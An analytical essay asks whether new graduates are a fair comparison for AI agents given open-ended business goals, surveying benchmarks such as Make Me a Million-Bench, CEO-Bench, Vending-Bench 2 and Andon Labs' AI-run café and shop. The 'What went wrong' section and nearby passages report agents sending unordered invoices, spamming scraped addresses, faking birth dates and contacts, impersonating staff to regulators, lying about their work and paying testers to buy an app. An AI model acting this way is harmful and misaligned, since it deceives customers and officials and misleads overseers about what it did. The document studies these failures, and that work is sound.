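# Are people given open-ended career or business goals a fair benchmark for AI agents?

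## What is an open-ended goal, and what can an agent's result be compared with?

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, that uses tools such as a browser, an email account or a bank card to act over many steps without a person dictating each one. Most tests give agents tasks with a known standard of success, such as repairing a program. Since 2025, researchers and companies have also given agents goals like "make a profit" or "raise money for charity" and left them to work out how. The results have often been poor. In *Make Me a Million-Bench*, which the AI testing company Andon Labs released in December 2026, models came up with their own businesses and competed on real profit, and all fifteen businesses lost money.

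One could reply that such results are weak evidence about AI in particular, because the goal is hard for anybody and a new graduate with the same money and instruction would probably lose the money too. Judging that reply requires knowing what an open-ended goal demands and what else an agent's result could be compared with.

### "Fix this bug" and "make as much money as possible"

A specified task is a job whose required output and standard of success somebody fixes in advance. For example, in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, an agent has to fix a security hole in a login system that opens when the password field is empty. Automatic tests then check that the system rejects both an empty password and a missing one. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that a task is good enough to use if two experts would independently agree on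 whether the agent had passed.

Specified tasks can be large. OpenAI built its GDPval test from hundreds of knowledge-work tasks in 44 occupations, with reference files to read and slides or spreadsheets to hand in. But each task is one-shot, and OpenAI acknowledges that the test leaves out work that requires a model to build up context or improve its work over several drafts.

In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each received $300, a computer and the instruction to "make as much money as possible". This is an open-ended goal, an instruction that names a result, such as profit, and lets the recipient choose the project and method. Nobody could have written the tests beforehand, because opening a T-shirt shop, running a translation service and keeping the $300 are all possible responses.

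The agent therefore has to do work that fixing a bug doesn't require. It has to choose a project without a quick way to check whether strangers will want it, and then it has to find those strangers. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an agent took over a working iPhone app with the prompt "Grow this business as much as possible, now." It did well at the part of the job that resembled bug-fixing, making several real improvements to the code, which impressed the testers. It then spent most of its 24 hours looking for a way to reach users, and the app grew only from 61 users to 66.

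Then there is the matter of when to stop or change course. A bug-fixer can stop when the tests pass. For a business, a week without sales might mean that the product is bad or only that too few people have seen it. Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026), in *CEO-Bench*, draw the same contrast between repairing a piece of software, where feedback comes quickly, and running a startup, where costs arrive at once and revenue or complaints come weeks later. Their agents run a simulated software company for 500 days. One might suspect that sheer length is what makes this hard, but when the researchers cut the period to 50 days, no model they tried finished above its starting cash. (Fifty days also gives an investment less time to pay off, so the experiment does not settle how much of the difficulty is length.)

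Some goals are more open-ended than others. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year and is scored only on its bank balance at the end. The agent chooses the suppliers, products and prices, but not the type of business. In most business simulations, the designers likewise choose the project and leave the method open. This matters when comparing an agent with a graduate, whose difficulty is supposed to lie largely in choosing a path, because these simulations test how well an agent runs a business someone else chose.

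### The harness

An agent's result depends on both the model and its harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a schedule. As Anthropic puts it, anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating the two together. Some writers use "harness" more narrowly. For example, Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* reserves "scaffolding" for the instructions and tools that the model works from, and "harness" for what keeps it running. Here "harness" covers both.

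The harness can have a large effect on an agent's result. *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) had eight models run a simulated online shop, once in a minimal harness and once in a richer one with built-in planning, memory and code execution. Averaged over the eight models, final assets were 53% higher in the richer harness. Qwen3.7-Max averaged about 20,700 yuan in the minimal harness, less than a simple hand-written program earned in the same shop. In the richer harness it averaged about 59,500 yuan, the best result of any agent, though its three runs there varied a great deal, so luck may explain some of the gap.

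### What a score measures

Testers use a number, the score, to learn about an ability, the construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) takes the term "construct" from social science and explains that a capability, unlike a person's height, can't be measured directly and has to be inferred. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) define construct validity as the degree to which a score gives evidence for claims about the thing the testers care about. In a test of mathematical reasoning, for example, the task might be school word problems and the score the share of exactly right answers. In the business tests, the task is to run a shop, the score is the final balance, and the construct is something like business sense or the ability to pursue an aim over a long time, though the designers do not all name the same one.

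A final balance depends on many abilities, and different mixtures of them can produce similar numbers. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), eighteen models each ran a simulated online shop for a year, five times. GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most, about fourteen times its starting stake, but ranked 16th at avoiding fraud. Claude Opus 4.7 was the best at both bargaining and avoiding fraud but ranked in the middle on earnings. A reader who saw only the balances would learn almost nothing about why GPT-5.6 Sol earned more.

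The ranking of models also depends on the simulated business. GPT-5.6 Sol is far ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 in CEO-Bench, where Sol's best run ended with $11.3 million, compared with about $71,000 for Opus 4.7. The order is reversed on Vending-Bench 2, where Opus 4.7 averages $10,937 and Sol $9,619, though the margins of error overlap. A plausible explanation is that Vending-Bench 2 rewards hard bargaining with suppliers, which is what Opus 4.7 does best. If so, making a profit requires different abilities in different simulated businesses, and a real business with real customers may require yet another mix.

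A score can understate or overstate an agent's ability. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* adopts the psychologist Chaz Firestone's distinction between performance, what a subject does on the day, and competence, what the subject is able to do. An agent may have the competence to sell something and still earn nothing because a website's check for robots stopped it at the sign-up page. An agent can also end with a high balance because it found a quirk of the simulator or because neglecting the shop happened to be profitable. In *Business Arena*, Pan, Lian and colleagues (2026) altered the mechanisms of their simulated shop one by one to check that good results reflected business skill instead.

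### Open-world evaluation

Some researchers have responded by moving out of the simulator and reading the whole record of what an agent did. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, call such a test an open-world evaluation: a long test in a real setting, which the testers run few times and judge largely by reading that record. They place a test along five dimensions:

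- Openness: whether the agent deals with live users, services or platforms or stays in a closed test environment.
- Complexity and duration: whether the task would take a person days or weeks, over many steps that depend on one another.
- Number of tasks: whether there are few enough for the testers to inspect each one closely.
- Human intervention: whether people may step in when something irrelevant to the ability under test blocks the agent.
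- Method of evaluation: whether the verdict rests mainly on a close reading of the agent's logs or on one aggregate number.

No single dimension determines whether a task is open-ended. Kapoor and colleagues count an experiment in which Claude played a Pokémon game, even though the game is a closed environment, because the experiment was a single long task that people judged by watching what happened.

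"Open-world" describes the test and "open-ended" describes the instruction, and a test can be one without the other. In their own trial, Kapoor and colleagues gave an agent a quite definite goal in a real setting, which was to publish a simple iPhone app in Apple's store. The agent succeeded, but the logs showed that it had made up a phone number for Apple's review form, a detail that a record of "published: yes" would have left out. Vending-Bench 2 sets a loosely specified goal inside a simulator and gives one number at the end. The AI Village, a project that has run leading models together on shared goals since April 2025, is both open-world and open-ended. It gives the models computers, internet access and instructions such as "build an audience on Substack", and then observes them for weeks.

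Tests this realistic tend to have small samples. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that run-to-run variation can exceed the differences between agents, so a test of this kind cannot cleanly rank them. The AI Village team describes its events as "existence proofs", which show that agents can do something but don't measure how often they would. A human result would be almost as hard to interpret if it came from one person's single attempt.

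### What to set the result against

A comparator is what an agent's result is compared with. Six are in use, and the same result can look like a success or a failure depending on which is used.

The most direct comparison is with a human baseline, the measured result of people who attempt the same task under stated conditions. Shi and colleagues had three people with no experience of e-commerce run the MerchantBench shop, and the best agent ended with 27.3% of their average assets. Such a comparison shows whether an agent does better or worse than those people under those conditions. How far the result applies beyond them depends on who they were, which is why, under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, testers should report the number of participants, their qualifications and how they were recruited. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks,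 standard tests for comparing models, and found that only 32.4% included a comparison with a human baseline.

When nobody has put people through the test, an agent's result can be compared with an estimate of what a good player could earn. *Vending-Bench 2*, a summary by the research group Epoch AI, gives Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could bring in about $63,000 in the simulated year. The leading model on Andon Labs' own table, GPT-6 Astra, averaged $15,515, or roughly a quarter of that. This comparison shows how much better an agent could do, but not that people would earn $63,000, since that figure is an estimate and not a result anyone achieved. The upper bound in CEO-Bench is more extreme. Chen and colleagues calculated that a near-ideal company could end with about $2.2 billion, some 170 times the best agent's cash and presumably far above what most human founders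 would reach.

A base rate is how often an outcome occurs in a whole population, such as the share of new firms that survive a year. It can show whether an agent's failure would have been unusual among people. For example, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that one model turned 1.7% of advertising clicks into purchases, compared with about 4% for a typical shop with human owners. This comparison is weak because the human-owned shops operated under different conditions. Most of them have presumably been open for longer than three days, and shops that sell nothing tend to close and drop out of the average.

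In a simulation, an agent's result can also be compared with that of a rule-based baseline, a fixed program that uses no AI model. The one in CEO-Bench holds its prices constant, concentrates on a few groups of customers and adjusts capacity to recent use. It finished with $15.8 million, more than any model's best run. This comparison shows whether a model's reasoning achieved more than a sensible routine would have. But the program's author usually knows the simulator well, and Chen and colleagues tried many settings for their baseline and reported the best. Churiwal, Arora and colleagues (2026) call the scripted shopkeeper in *KiranaBench*, which runs a simulated Indian general store, "a yardstick, not an entrant" because it sees the stock directly, while the models must rely on reports from staff.

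A do-nothing baseline is the result of taking no action. Comparing an agent's result with it shows whether acting was better than not acting. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing scores 38% on the airline section of τ-bench, a customer-service test, because the right response to some requests is to leave the bookings as they are. In business tests, this baseline depends on running costs. An agent with $300 and no rent to pay breaks even by doing nothing. The store in KiranaBench owes rent and wages every day, so it loses about 115,000 rupees in a month without a manager. Two of the four models that Churiwal and colleagues tested lost more than that, one of them mainly because it kept ordering goods it could not sell.

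Finally, one can compare an agent with an earlier model. In a chess tournament at the AI Village, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 15 matches and the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 completed 8. On Vending-Bench 2, the best score has risen by about $822 a month. If the harness and the setting stay the same, this comparison shows how fast agents are improving, but not whether they perform well yet.

How good an agent's result looks depends heavily on what it is compared with. The best agent in MerchantBench finished with about twenty times its starting money and more than twice what the rule-based program made, but barely a quarter of what three novices averaged.

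An owner deciding whether to give an agent a bank card may care very little how a person would have done at the same open-ended goal, since any money the agent loses is gone either way. The comparison matters more to someone who takes the loss as a sign that agents lack an ability that people have, because that conclusion includes a claim about people that often nobody has tested. *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* uses the word "anthropofabulation" for the habit of exaggerating what humans can do. Its example is bending a wire into a hook, which researchers on animal intelligence had assumed was simple for people but which turned out to be surprisingly hard. The claim that people would have made money where agents lost it needs to be tested in the same way.

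## How have agents done when told to make money or build an audience?

### Agents that chose their own business

Make Me a Million-Bench, from December 5, 2026, is the most recent evidence on what agents do with real money and a free choice of business. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Each model ran five businesses, with $1,000 for each business, and had 77 hours to make a profit.

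According to Faisal, every business had a US bank account, a debit card, a way of taking card payments, web hosting, a browser and email, and its agent could start sub-agents to do part of the work. The rules prohibited the agents from writing to strangers uninvited. They also required the agents to deliver within 24 hours, offer easy refunds and sell something that a customer couldn't get just by asking a chatbot. Human help was barred too, though perhaps not completely, since Astra filed 21 requests for it and Faisal mentions tasks that Astra and Claude passed to a person.

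The fifteen businesses lost a total of $2,742, and ten sold nothing. The table below combines Andon Labs' results for each business with Faisal's revenue figures. Spending here is revenue plus loss, and excludes the cost of running the models, which Andon Labs did not publish.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Spending | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
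| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $447 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $1,711 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $1,410 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

Claude found customers, all through Google ads, but it spent more than they paid. Its funeral business, Same Day Funeral Programs, took two orders worth $338, and Rescheck Desk, which prepared the energy-code reports that builders need for permits, took four worth $316. The funeral business lost $503, so it must have spent about $841, or $420 for each order of $169. Rescheck Desk came closer to breaking even, spending about $112 for each order of $79. A new advertiser usually wastes some money finding out which ads work, so the gap might have narrowed with time, but 77 hours is too short to tell.

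Astra came first without a single sale. It spent only $65 per business on advertising, and it read the 24-hour delivery rule so literally that it turned away people who wanted to pay. Faisal quotes Andon Labs' explanation that Astra won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy." *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, reports that Andon Labs attributed this conclusion more to pessimism than to data. The pessimism was justified, since an agent that left its $1,000 in the bank would have beaten all fifteen businesses, and Astra came closest to doing that. First place is therefore poor evidence of business skill, and five businesses per model may also be too few to separate skill from luck.

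The seven agents in Bottleneck Labs' 72-hour trial had less money and far fewer rules. Each had $300, an unrestricted Mac mini, a bank account, a Stripe payment account, an email address and a browsing service meant to get past websites' bot checks. They were told to make as much money as they could, but their only revenue was $5 that Grok 4.5 paid itself. Together they spent $360 of their own money, and running the models cost about $2,800.

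The agents sold mostly by email. Qwen 3.8 built a service that checked public software projects for faults, and it emailed free reports to the projects' owners. When its email provider blocked it from sending more, it paid for a second provider, which also blocked it temporarily. It then noticed that Stripe automatically emails invoices to customers, and it sent 50 invoices, totaling $12,350, to people who had ordered nothing. In its recorded reasoning, it considered whether this was too aggressive and concluded that it was "a legitimate sales action". Grok collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from Hacker News, a forum for programmers, to advertise a résumé-rewriting service. One recipient complained publicly of getting about three of these emails a day. Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and cancelled the invoices.

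Despite 2,797 emails, the seven agents' sites had only 11 genuine visitors. In Make Me a Million-Bench, Claude made 11 sales, at 1.7% of clicks, which implies roughly 650 visits. At that rate, 11 visitors would have produced about 0.2 sales. The zero revenue Bottleneck Labs reported therefore shows that the agents could not bring people to their sites, but it shows very little about whether anyone would have bought what was there. A developer who received a free inspection from Qwen's service called it useful and recommended it publicly, as agreed, which is one small sign that someone might have.

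### Agents that ran a business someone else had chosen

Finding customers should be easier for a business that already has some. *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes an earlier Bottleneck Labs trial that tested something like this. GPT 5.6 Sol took over the iPhone app GutCheck, along with a Mac mini, an email account and $350, $100 of it on a virtual payment card. It had 24 hours and no limit on model usage.

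The agent sensibly checked its cash, users, subscriptions and where new users came from, and decided its time was better spent on growth than on engineering. It then failed to get onto almost every platform where it might have advertised. With time running out, it paid $99.50 to a service that recruits people to test apps, ordered 50 testers and set up the campaign to reward them for buying the app. It also changed the price six times in the last 12 hours and finally made the app free. It brought in no new revenue. Bottleneck Labs puts the loss at $447, far more than the $99.50 that left the accounts, presumably because the larger figure includes the cost of the model.

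Andon Labs has run longer trials with larger budgets. In April 2026 it opened a café in Stockholm under an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that Mona was told to run a profitable café, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the details. Mona had about $21,000. Human baristas made the coffee and took instructions from the agent over Slack, a workplace messaging service. Mona chose neither the site nor the type of business, because Andon Labs had already signed the lease.

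Mona handled the setup well. It arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, opened accounts with wholesalers and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. It did worse at daily ordering. Some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. According to Andon Labs' account, quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), Mona also ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches.

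The café's early sales looked promising, with PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reporting 44,000 Swedish kronor (about $4,659) in the first two weeks. When The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) covered the café in May, sales had passed $5,700, but less than $5,000 of the budget remained. Landymore blames needless supplies, but this is probably unfair to the agent, because supplies such as gloves and napkins are cheap and the newspaper attributes much of the spending to one-time setup costs.

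The more serious problem appeared later. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, found in November that the café made fewer than 10 sales on most days. It had brought in about $330 a day in its first two weeks, far more than ten coffees would. Sales likely fell in part because many customers in April came for the novelty of an AI-run café. On many days, the agent's token costs, the charges for the text that the model reads and writes, equalled or exceeded the café's revenue. But a human manager's salary or one barista's wages would also have exceeded that revenue.

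Andon Labs also opened a shop in San Francisco that month, run by an agent called Luna. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Luna had $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of turning a profit. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* describes how Luna chose the stock, prices, opening hours, suppliers and the two people who would work at the register. The staff greet customers and restock shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that a lead agent in Andon Labs' shops and cafés directs sub-agents that handle purchasing, customers and logistics, and that the lead agent screened applicants and interviewed them by phone when the café needed a barista.

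Luna forecast a profit within three months. The founders told KTVU that this was unlikely, and they were right. In September, *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026) reported Andon Labs as saying that the shop and the café were both still losing money, with high rents and human wages. Andon Labs also said that both businesses ran noticeably better whenever it switched to a better model, and that it expects them to become profitable eventually.

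A vending machine is the exception to all these losses. In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs let an agent stock and price the goods in a machine at Anthropic's office. The agent did badly in the first phase, in 2025. It gave products away, turned down good deals, spent money on tungsten cubes and claimed to have a body. Newer models did better in the second phase, and technews reports that by the end of 2025 the best of them could run the machine at a profit.

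Better models were part of the reason, but they can't fully explain why the machine did better than the shops, which opened later and still lost money. An office vending machine presumably pays no rent or wages, and people walk past it all day, so much of the work of finding customers, which defeated the other agents, was already done. The profit also depended on customers behaving reasonably well. When Anthropic and Andon Labs put a similar machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, reporters quickly manipulated the agent, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026).

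### Building an audience

The AI Village has given its agents goals to make money and goals to attract attention. Over nine months in 2025 it set 16 goals, each of which took between 20 and 80 hours. Every agent had a computer, internet access, Google office accounts and access to a shared chat room. At first, four agents worked for two hours each weekday. By the end of the year, ten or more were working for four or five hours.

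In its own review of the year, AI Village reports that the agents organized an event in a San Francisco park, where 23 people came to hear an interactive story the agents had written. In a competition to run the most successful merchandise store, they sold about $200 worth of goods. Claude Opus 4 won with a profit of $126, against roughly $40 for its rivals. In the autumn, each agent wrote a Substack newsletter, and the most popular, by Claude Opus 4.5, gained 98 subscribers in a week. The agents also recruited 39 people for a psychology-style experiment they had designed, but it had no control condition.

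The agents had varying amounts of human help. During the event and an earlier fundraiser that raised about $2,000 for charity, members of the public could talk to the agents in the chat room and helped them. The team closed the chat to outsiders partway through the merchandise competition. After that, the team stepped in mainly to set new goals or to help when agents were badly stuck.

Even then the agents had an advantage over a stranger starting a newsletter. People were already watching the AI Village online, and according to the review, these viewers often served as the agents' customers and readers. Ninety-eight subscribers in a week could be a respectable start for an unknown writer, but some of them presumably subscribed because the writer was an AI they had been following. Some of Mona's early customers presumably also came because Mona was an AI. A person doing the same work would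 not have had that novelty to draw an audience.

### What went wrong

Agents failed by not finding buyers, by doing nothing, by making things up, by getting stuck in software and by losing track of what they had done. One failure often led to another.

The most common failure is a lack of buyers, though the circumstances differ. Bottleneck Labs' seven agents hardly reached anyone. Claude reached several hundred people and sold to some of them, at a loss. Mona's café, on a real street, had an early rush of customers but couldn't keep them coming. Only Claude's and Mona's results give much evidence of whether people wanted the product. GPT 5.6 Sol also struggled to find buyers for each business it ran. In the seven-agent trial, it offered to repair companies' web pages within 48 hours, sent 20 messages and got no replies.

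Almost all of Bottleneck Labs' seven agents chose to sleep for most of their time, and Muse, a model from Meta, slept for more than 40 of its 72 hours. Waiting makes sense for a business that has just sent out offers and expects answers, but much less sense for one with no visitors. Astra's inaction instead followed from a forecast that spending money would lose money. In the AI Village, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 stayed busy but neglected their goals for weeks in favour of spreadsheets. The newer GPT-5.2 had not done this by the end of 2025, so the habit may belong to particular models more than to agents in general.

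Agents also invented facts, sometimes causing problems for other people. Gemini 4 Neon twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it did not have. PYMNTS reports that Mona impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators. According to an entry in the OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), Luna lied about what it had done in the shop, but an AI system wrote that entry, so it deserves less weight than a reporter's account. Claude agents in the AI Village tried to send about 300 emails while promoting a tool for people in poverty and an online game. Most of the emails contained false claims, such as partnerships with charities that did not exist. Only a few dozen arrived, because the agents had made up many of the addresses.

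Not all of these false claims were clearly lies. The AI Village team reviewed 109,000 summaries of its agents' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent stated that it would fabricate something and then did so. Many more false claims came without a stated intent to fabricate. When o3 could not find real data, for example, it would fill the gap with plausible placeholders and later treat them as real. This is how the agents came to agree that they had a list of 93 contacts for their park event. No such list existed, and each agent lost more than eight hours to the mistake. Models also differ in what they will falsify. Claude Fable 5.2 was given the same kind of form as Gemini and refused to enter a false birth date, calling it "a false statement about identity."

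Software problems hurt GPT 5.6 Sol the most in the 24-hour trial. It could not post on Reddit or on Product Hunt, a site where people announce new products, and sign-in errors kept it from buying ads from Apple or Meta. The founder of a patient support group gave it permission to mention the app on the group's forum, but a bot check blocked it, so it asked him to post the message instead, and he agreed. The web browser also used up the computer's memory and froze the agent's work for three hours, apparently without the agent noticing the cause.

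Some of this was the testers' fault. The agent could not pay with one of its cards because the bank's card-issuing tool was broken, and Bottleneck Labs admits it had not tested adequately for this problem. The agent's session for the other card had expired, and when it logged back in with the wrong email address, it found an empty account. The result reflects the harness as well as the model, and it is hard to say how the agent would have done with a working card.

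Still, software trouble explains only part of the losses. The agents in the seven-agent trial had browsing tools designed to get past robot checks, and they earned nothing either. In Make Me a Million-Bench, the agents built websites, bought ads and took payments without much apparent difficulty, but still lost money. They seem to have struggled instead to get people to buy at a price that covered the cost of reaching them.

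The last source of failure is memory, and the café is the clearest example. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suggested that Mona reordered items once the earlier orders had dropped out of this window. That would explain the huge surplus of napkins. It doesn't explain why Mona ordered eggs for a café without a stove, or canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. Those mistakes look more like ignorance of the café's kitchen than a memory failure.

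Memory can also hurt an agent's performance. Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't list a product for most of two weeks in the merchandise competition because it kept clicking in the wrong place. It recorded each failure in its memory as a system fault, so it expected the next misclick to be one too. The AI Village team notes that it runs only one copy of each model, so it can't tell whether a fresh copy of Gemini would have done the same.

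These failures happened together in the trials that ended worst. GPT 5.6 Sol bought its testers after robot checks and broken sign-ins had stopped it from advertising in the ordinary way. Qwen sent its invoices after two email providers had blocked it. A log that recorded only "fraudulent invoices" would leave out the agent's earlier, failed attempt to sell something in a more ordinary way. That attempt doesn't excuse the invoices, but it suggests that an agent with better access to customers might have behaved better and earned more.

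### Did any person attempt the same thing?

None of the testers appears to have given a person the same instruction, money, tools and deadline as the agent. The comparisons they offer instead vary by trial.

The only human figure in Make Me a Million-Bench is the 4% of clicks that a typical human-run shop turns into sales. No person received the same $1,000 and 77 hours. In the GutCheck trial, people had built the app and attracted its first 61 users before the agent took over. That is a human result of a sort, but without knowing how long it took, nobody can compare it with the agent's five new users in a day. The seven-agent trial compared models only with each other.

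The café and the shop compete with businesses that people run, but Andon Labs did not open a second café with a human manager, the same lease and the same $21,000. Without one, it is hard to tell whether poor results come from the agent or from something like a poor location, which would hurt any manager. The test at Anthropic's office compared earlier models with later ones. People have played a simulated version of the vending business, but that differs from stocking a real machine for real colleagues.

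The AI Village came closest to a controlled comparison when it gave some of its goals to a single agent working alone, which typically did about as well as the whole group. That helps show what teamwork adds, but it doesn't show whether a person with a laptop, the same 20 to 80 hours and no existing audience would have sold more than $200 of merchandise.

A person would easily have avoided some of these failures. Anyone who could open the café's storeroom would have seen the gloves, and few people would have needed two weeks to list a T-shirt. It is much less clear that a person would have found buyers for a three-day-old business.

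## Why might a new graduate be the right comparison?

Someone who doubts that a person would have done better can defend the agents in four steps:

1. An instruction such as "make money" leaves out the product, the customer and the method.
2. A new graduate with broad knowledge, no track record and no further instructions faces the same gap.
3. Most people in that position achieve little at first.
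4. So an agent's poor result shows a shortfall against people only if matched people would have done better. (Matched people have similar knowledge and experience, and receive the same instruction, money, tools and time.)

The conclusion is modest and doesn't depend on "make money" being an unclear instruction. If matched people would have done no better than an agent, the agent hasn't fallen short of them. The other three steps give a reason to suspect that matched people would not have done better, and the argument could go wrong there.

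### Who has made the argument?

Nobody appears to have published the argument in this form. The closest is a remark in *My pitch for the AI Village* (2025) by Kokotajlo, who came up with much of the idea for that project. He values the AI Village because nobody breaks the problem down for the agents. "Like (unguided) humans", they have to turn a vague goal into a project they can finish. But he doesn't say that unguided humans mostly fail, or that an agent's failure should therefore count for less.

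Nor did anyone make the argument in the long discussion under the post. One commenter suggested giving the agents goals that many people in fact pursue, such as making as much money as possible. The commenter expected agents with such a goal to behave less kindly than they had when raising money for charity, and wasn't asking whether they would earn as much as a person. (The AI Village team replied that this had been a leading candidate for the first goal, but that the agents had no bank accounts and would probably leak the details of any they got. Gemini had tweeted its own Twitter password the day before.)

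Kokotajlo worried that the AI Village might make agents look less capable than they are. He suspected that the harness, the agents' lack of training in how to use it, and their tendency to get in one another's way were holding them back. The graduate argument is a different defense, because it would still apply if better software and more training removed those obstacles. Strangers would still have no particular reason to buy from a new company.

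After Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed testing whether an AI could turn $100,000 into $1 million, Hackaday's *The Turing Test Is Dead Long Live the Turing Test* (2023) responded that by this measure "most of us aren't intelligent, either." This is a related but cruder argument, because it concerns people in general and a far harder target. The four-step version has no named proponent, so it has to be judged on its premises.

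### How much does the instruction leave out?

Trials differ in how much they leave to the agents. Bottleneck Labs left nearly everything to its seven agents. Make Me a Million-Bench had rules about delivery, refunds and uninvited messages but still allowed a wide choice of business. Claude's five businesses included Same Day Funeral Programs and Santa Picked Up. In the GutCheck trial the product already existed, but reaching users was still the main obstacle, which suggests that supplying the product removes less of the difficulty than one might expect. The argument for comparing agents to new graduates is weaker for simulations that fix the type of business.

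A less specific goal isn't necessarily harder. A person told to make money may do anything that a person told to make money from T-shirts may do, and may also do something easier. An open goal is hard when the person has to choose among options with little sign of which will work, and each takes time and money to try. Someone who already knew a reliable way to make money would find the open goal easier, and most people do know one, which is to get a job.

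### Does a graduate face the same gap?

A new graduate is a fair comparison as far as the wording of the goal goes, because the graduate and the agent would read the same sentence and learn equally little from it about what to sell. Both have also studied much more than they have practiced, and neither has anyone to vouch for them. The GutCheck agent began with an empty inbox and no past customers of its own.

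New graduates know their own abilities better than the agents do. Kokotajlo wrote that the agents had to find projects they could achieve as AI agents, and that most of their plans failed because they did not realize the limits of their abilities. Graduates can misjudge a market just as badly, but they have had some twenty years to find out what they can do, so few would plan a campaign around a website they turn out to be unable to join.

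A graduate can also ask people for help, and it isn't clear whether a fair comparison should allow this. The AI Village agents asked a venue called Lighthaven to host their event. A commenter speaking for the venue said it declined largely because an event there would have felt "more fake" than one at a mainstream venue. The commenter wanted to see whether agents could win over strangers with no special interest in AI. The AI Village team mostly agreed, but added that an agent shows useful ability if it works out for itself which sympathetic people to ask. The same seems true of people. A graduate whose first customer is an uncle has still made a sale, but allowing graduates to ask relatives makes them a harder benchmark for agents to match.

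### Do most people achieve little at first?

Evidence about graduates and founders has to settle this, but the claim needs sharpening before any figures can test it.

A graduate who left the $1,000 in the bank and started no business would have achieved little, but would still have ended up with more money than every business in Make Me a Million-Bench. Comparing the agents with people therefore excuses their losses only if most people would have lost a similar amount. That is plausible for people who feel obliged to start a business, because they too would have to buy advertising before they knew what worked. It is less plausible for people who understand that they are allowed to spend nothing.

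"At first" is vague too. Very few new companies can make a profit in three days, but a person can make money in that time without really starting a company. One reader of the Hackaday post thought an AI should have to run a simple business, and had earlier proposed window cleaning. A graduate with $300, a bucket and a free weekend could probably clean enough windows to make a profit. An agent can't clean windows itself, although it could try to hire someone who can.

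So the premise that "a new graduate would struggle too" may be true of graduates who have to do everything through a laptop but false of those who can also use their hands. Graduates limited to a laptop are closer to the agent's position, but they are also further from the person the premise brings to mind, a young person with all the usual options.

### What follows from a failure?

Suppose, for illustration, that nine in ten matched graduates would fail to make a profit. An observer thinks an agent is equally likely to be as good as these graduates or hopeless (certain to fail). If the agent fails once, the observer should raise the chance that it is hopeless from 50% to 1 / (1 + 0.9), or about 53%. If only one in ten graduates would have failed, the same result should raise the chance to 1 / (1 + 0.1), or about 91%.

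This is the sense in which the graduate argument limits what a failure can show: the more often people would fail, the less a failure reveals about how an agent compares with them. But the protection wears off with repetition. If the agent fails five times out of five, as each model did in Make Me a Million-Bench, the chance that it is hopeless rises to about 63% even when nine in ten graduates would fail. (This treats the five attempts as independent, which is generous, since all five businesses ran in the same week under the same rules.)

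The calculation doesn't make it any more likely that the agent is as good as a graduate, and each failure is slight evidence against it. Even if graduates would also have failed to sell funeral programs, the agent's failure doesn't show that it is at their level, because a far less capable agent would have failed too.

The argument also doesn't count against conclusions that don't mention people. Bottleneck Labs, for example, answered "Not yet" when it asked whether a frontier agent with all the tools of a real business could generate real business outcomes.

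### Why a graduate and not an expert or an average adult?

The case for a graduate rests on the position that graduates are in more than on how clever they are.

An expert brings experience that the agent has had no chance to acquire. A founder who has built three online shops over ten years knows which suppliers answer the phone and which advertisements waste money. If an agent does worse than her, it may lack business sense or it may lack only her years of practice, and we can't tell which from the result. The comparison shows how much room the agent has for improvement, but not that it lacks something people in general have.

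Most adults aren't in the agent's position, so an average adult is a weaker comparison than it seems, even for a claim about people in general. Many adults have worked for decades, know a trade and have former colleagues to call, and few are choosing a path from nothing. If a randomly chosen adult beat the agent, the explanation might be that he already knew a trade such as plumbing.

A new graduate has studied a lot but practiced little, and has to choose what to do next. When a graduate does better than an agent, long experience can't be the reason, so the result is a better measure of the ability to handle an open-ended goal.

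New graduates are still only a rough match for AI agents. A leading model has absorbed more about law, programming and marketing than any new graduate, so someone who cared only about knowledge might compare it with an expert instead. Graduates also vary widely. A business graduate with wealthy parents would presumably use $1,000 differently from a history graduate with debts.

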